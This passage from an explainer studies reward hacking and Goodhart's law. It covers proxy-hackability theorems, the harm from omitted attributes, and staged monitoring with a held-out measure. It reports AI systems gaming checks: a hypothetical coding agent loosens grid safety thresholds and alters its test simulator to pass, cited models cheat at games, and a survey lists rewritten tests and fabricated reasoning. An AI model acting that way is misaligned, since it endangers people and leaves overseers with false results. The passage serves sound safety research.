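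In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If she rewards the robot only for the attic, it can raise P by cleaning the attic alone instead of the other two rooms, which lowers V from 2 to 1. If she rewards it for both the attic and the bedroom, and each room is either cleaned or not, the proxy is unhackable. Any switch that raises P increases the number of clean rewarded rooms by at least one and loses at most the kitchen, so V cannot fall.

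This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, so P is 0.9 and V is 1.9. If it starts cleaning the attic every time but stops cleaning the kitchen, P rises to 1 and V falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the agent can adjust its probabilities slightly in any direction, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as V does, unless P or V rates them all equally. The proof assumes finitely many situations and actions, with rewards that depend only on the current ones. P and V are then weighted sums of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Each set of weights can be drawn as an arrow, like the effect vectors in the section on testing proxies. Unless the two arrows point the same way, some small change raises P and lowers V. The result still holds if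 we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, because the agent can still adjust them slightly.

The theorem doesn't apply to a finite list of policies. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that doesn't simply copy V's ranking. An employer who lets staff choose only among a few approved procedures can therefore check the proxy on each pair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee of this limited kind for a corrected proxy. It covers only the policy that maximises the corrected proxy and a reference policy, not others the agent might try while optimising.

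The definition is also so strict that a proxy counts as hackable even if the worst possible loss is tiny or the agent would never discover it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a hackable proxy will do harm.

### Leaving out part of what the principal values

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show when harm is certain. In their model, V depends on several attributes that compete for limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of them. In one example, a system recommends content, and V is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of the squares of these four attributes can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality.

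Suppose the system starts with 1 of each rewarded attribute and 7 of each omitted one, then shifts resources evenly from the omitted pair to the rewarded pair.

| Each rewarded attribute | Each omitted attribute | P | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy serves its purpose until P reaches 10. Beyond that, each increase in P does more harm than good, and the last increase of 0.1 lowers V by 1.9.

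The loss is limited here because no attribute falls below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted attribute can get sufficiently bad, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes V below any given level. The theorem requires that V and the use of resources both rise with every attribute, and that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable, for example because of diminishing returns. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding measured work could also displace unmeasured work, but there the principal knew the costs and could choose the reward accordingly.

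The designer can avoid this problem in two ways. One is to have the system hold the omitted attributes constant, if it can, so that any gain in P is a gain in V. The other is to keep updating the proxy so that it always rewards the attributes where extra resources add the most value. At the start of the example, resources add seven times as much value in revenue or engagement as in diversity or well-being, so the proxy should reward revenue and engagement. Once all four attributes reach 5, no shift of resources adds value, and the designer should stop the system. Updating is certain to help only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates. The designer also has to know the levels of the omitted attributes.

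### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify to make a fixed objective safe when it rewards outcomes without regard to how the agent achieves them. In one of their examples, a utility company rewards a coding agent for preventing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also alters the simulator so that its code still passes, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would be too incompetent to do this.

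Their main theorem gives the minimum information about V that a proxy must contain for performance to reach a safety threshold T:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(T, u).

Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for, and u is slightly above the average V obtained by optimising an objective unrelated to V. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses that come up heads with probabilities T and u. The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and fully optimises a fixed proxy. It also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, or about which outcomes are achievable.

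With T = 0.5 and u = 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. If p is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues have not measured the true requirement, but they expect it to be far larger, because describing one outcome in full might take terabytes and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

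The assumption that outcomes are unrelated is also doubtful, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike others. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value. They argue that the requirement would still be huge, because reaching a group may be no easier for an agent than reaching a single outcome in it.

The theorem doesn't cover an objective that the designer keeps correcting as the agent acts, or an agent whose capability is limited. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the agent optimises weakly enough, even a proxy with very little information about V can produce better results than an uninformed policy. The result requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. It shows that a suitable proxy and level of optimisation pressure exist, but doesn't identify them.

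Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a set limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They also think failure under strong pressure is the plausible default. This second claim is harder to establish, since the theorems on tails also include favourable cases. But the rare-error example supports their narrower point about locating the breaking point, because data up to P = 5 contain almost no sign of the collapse at 5.5.

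### What AI systems have done under pressure

In 2022, Pan and colleagues optimised deliberately flawed rewards and found reward hacking in five of nine settings, according to Skalse and colleagues. That same year, Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial failures, because their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy. They warned that their results might not hold for more capable models.

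*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested whether five current models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, would cheat at text-based games. For most models and games, cheating became steadily more common as the task got harder. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. When models kept a memory between games, those that had cheated once tended to do so again. The study tested finished models, so it doesn't show how cheating develops in training, but it suggests that a designer who sets a harder target may get more cheating instead of more effort.

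Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey the forms reward hacking takes, from padded or flattering answers to fabricated reasoning and rewritten software tests. They also warn that when developers repeatedly update a model and its evaluator together, the two may develop the same blind spots. Repeated correction, the remedy in several of the theorems, therefore needs some information from outside that loop.

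### Monitoring with a held-out measure

The best source is a direct measure of V that plays no part in the reward. The designer needs it only for a sample, so a slow and expensive measure will do. The Kenyan study used a separate exam that didn't count towards the prizes.

The designer can then increase the pressure in stages:

1. Before starting, she fixes the smallest acceptable gain in V per unit of P, the number of direct measurements, and what she will do if the gain is too small.
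2. She increases the pressure by one step.
3. She measures V directly for a random sample of what the scheme now produces, and separately for the highest scorers.
4. She compares the gains in V and P since the previous step. If V has gained too little, she returns to the previous step and revises the proxy before going further.

Suppose a firm scores several designs in a simulation and builds the one with the highest score. The simulation has the rare error of 10 from the earlier example, but the firm doesn't know this. Comparing more designs makes the optimisation stronger.

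| Designs compared | Average P of the winner | Average V of the winner | Average V if errors were normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The firm decides beforehand that V must rise by at least 0.3 for each unit of P. Going from 1 design to 10 passes easily. Going from 10 to 100 must raise V by at least 1.5 to pass, but V falls by 0.3. With 20 direct measurements at each step, the change in V has a standard error of about 0.35, so the shortfall of 1.8 is about five standard errors. If the firm required only that V not fall, it would need about 110 measurements at each step to detect the drop with reasonable confidence.

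The firm could safely go back to comparing 10 designs, but it would do better to find the cause. If it inspected the highest scorers, it would learn that almost every score above 5.5 comes from a fault in the simulation. It could then compare 1,000 designs, discard any that score above 5.5, and get an average V of about 3.2.

The right repair depends on the cause. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards, which the designer has to rewrite, from loosely constrained environments, where she has to fix bugs or enforce rules she had left implicit. For instance, if the utility company's agent can edit the simulator, a better formula for scoring the simulation won't help until the company removes that access.

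The held-out measure can also become a target. Suppose a designer tries 20 useless revisions of a proxy, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. She should therefore confirm any success on fresh cases, and keep the results of individual checks away from anyone whose pay or training depends on P.

Random checks often miss rare disasters. If one result in 1,000 is disastrous, a random sample of 100 will miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time. Returning to the previous step doesn't help if the damage is permanent. The utility company should therefore test its agent on an isolated copy of the grid's software before it lets the agent change a real safety threshold.
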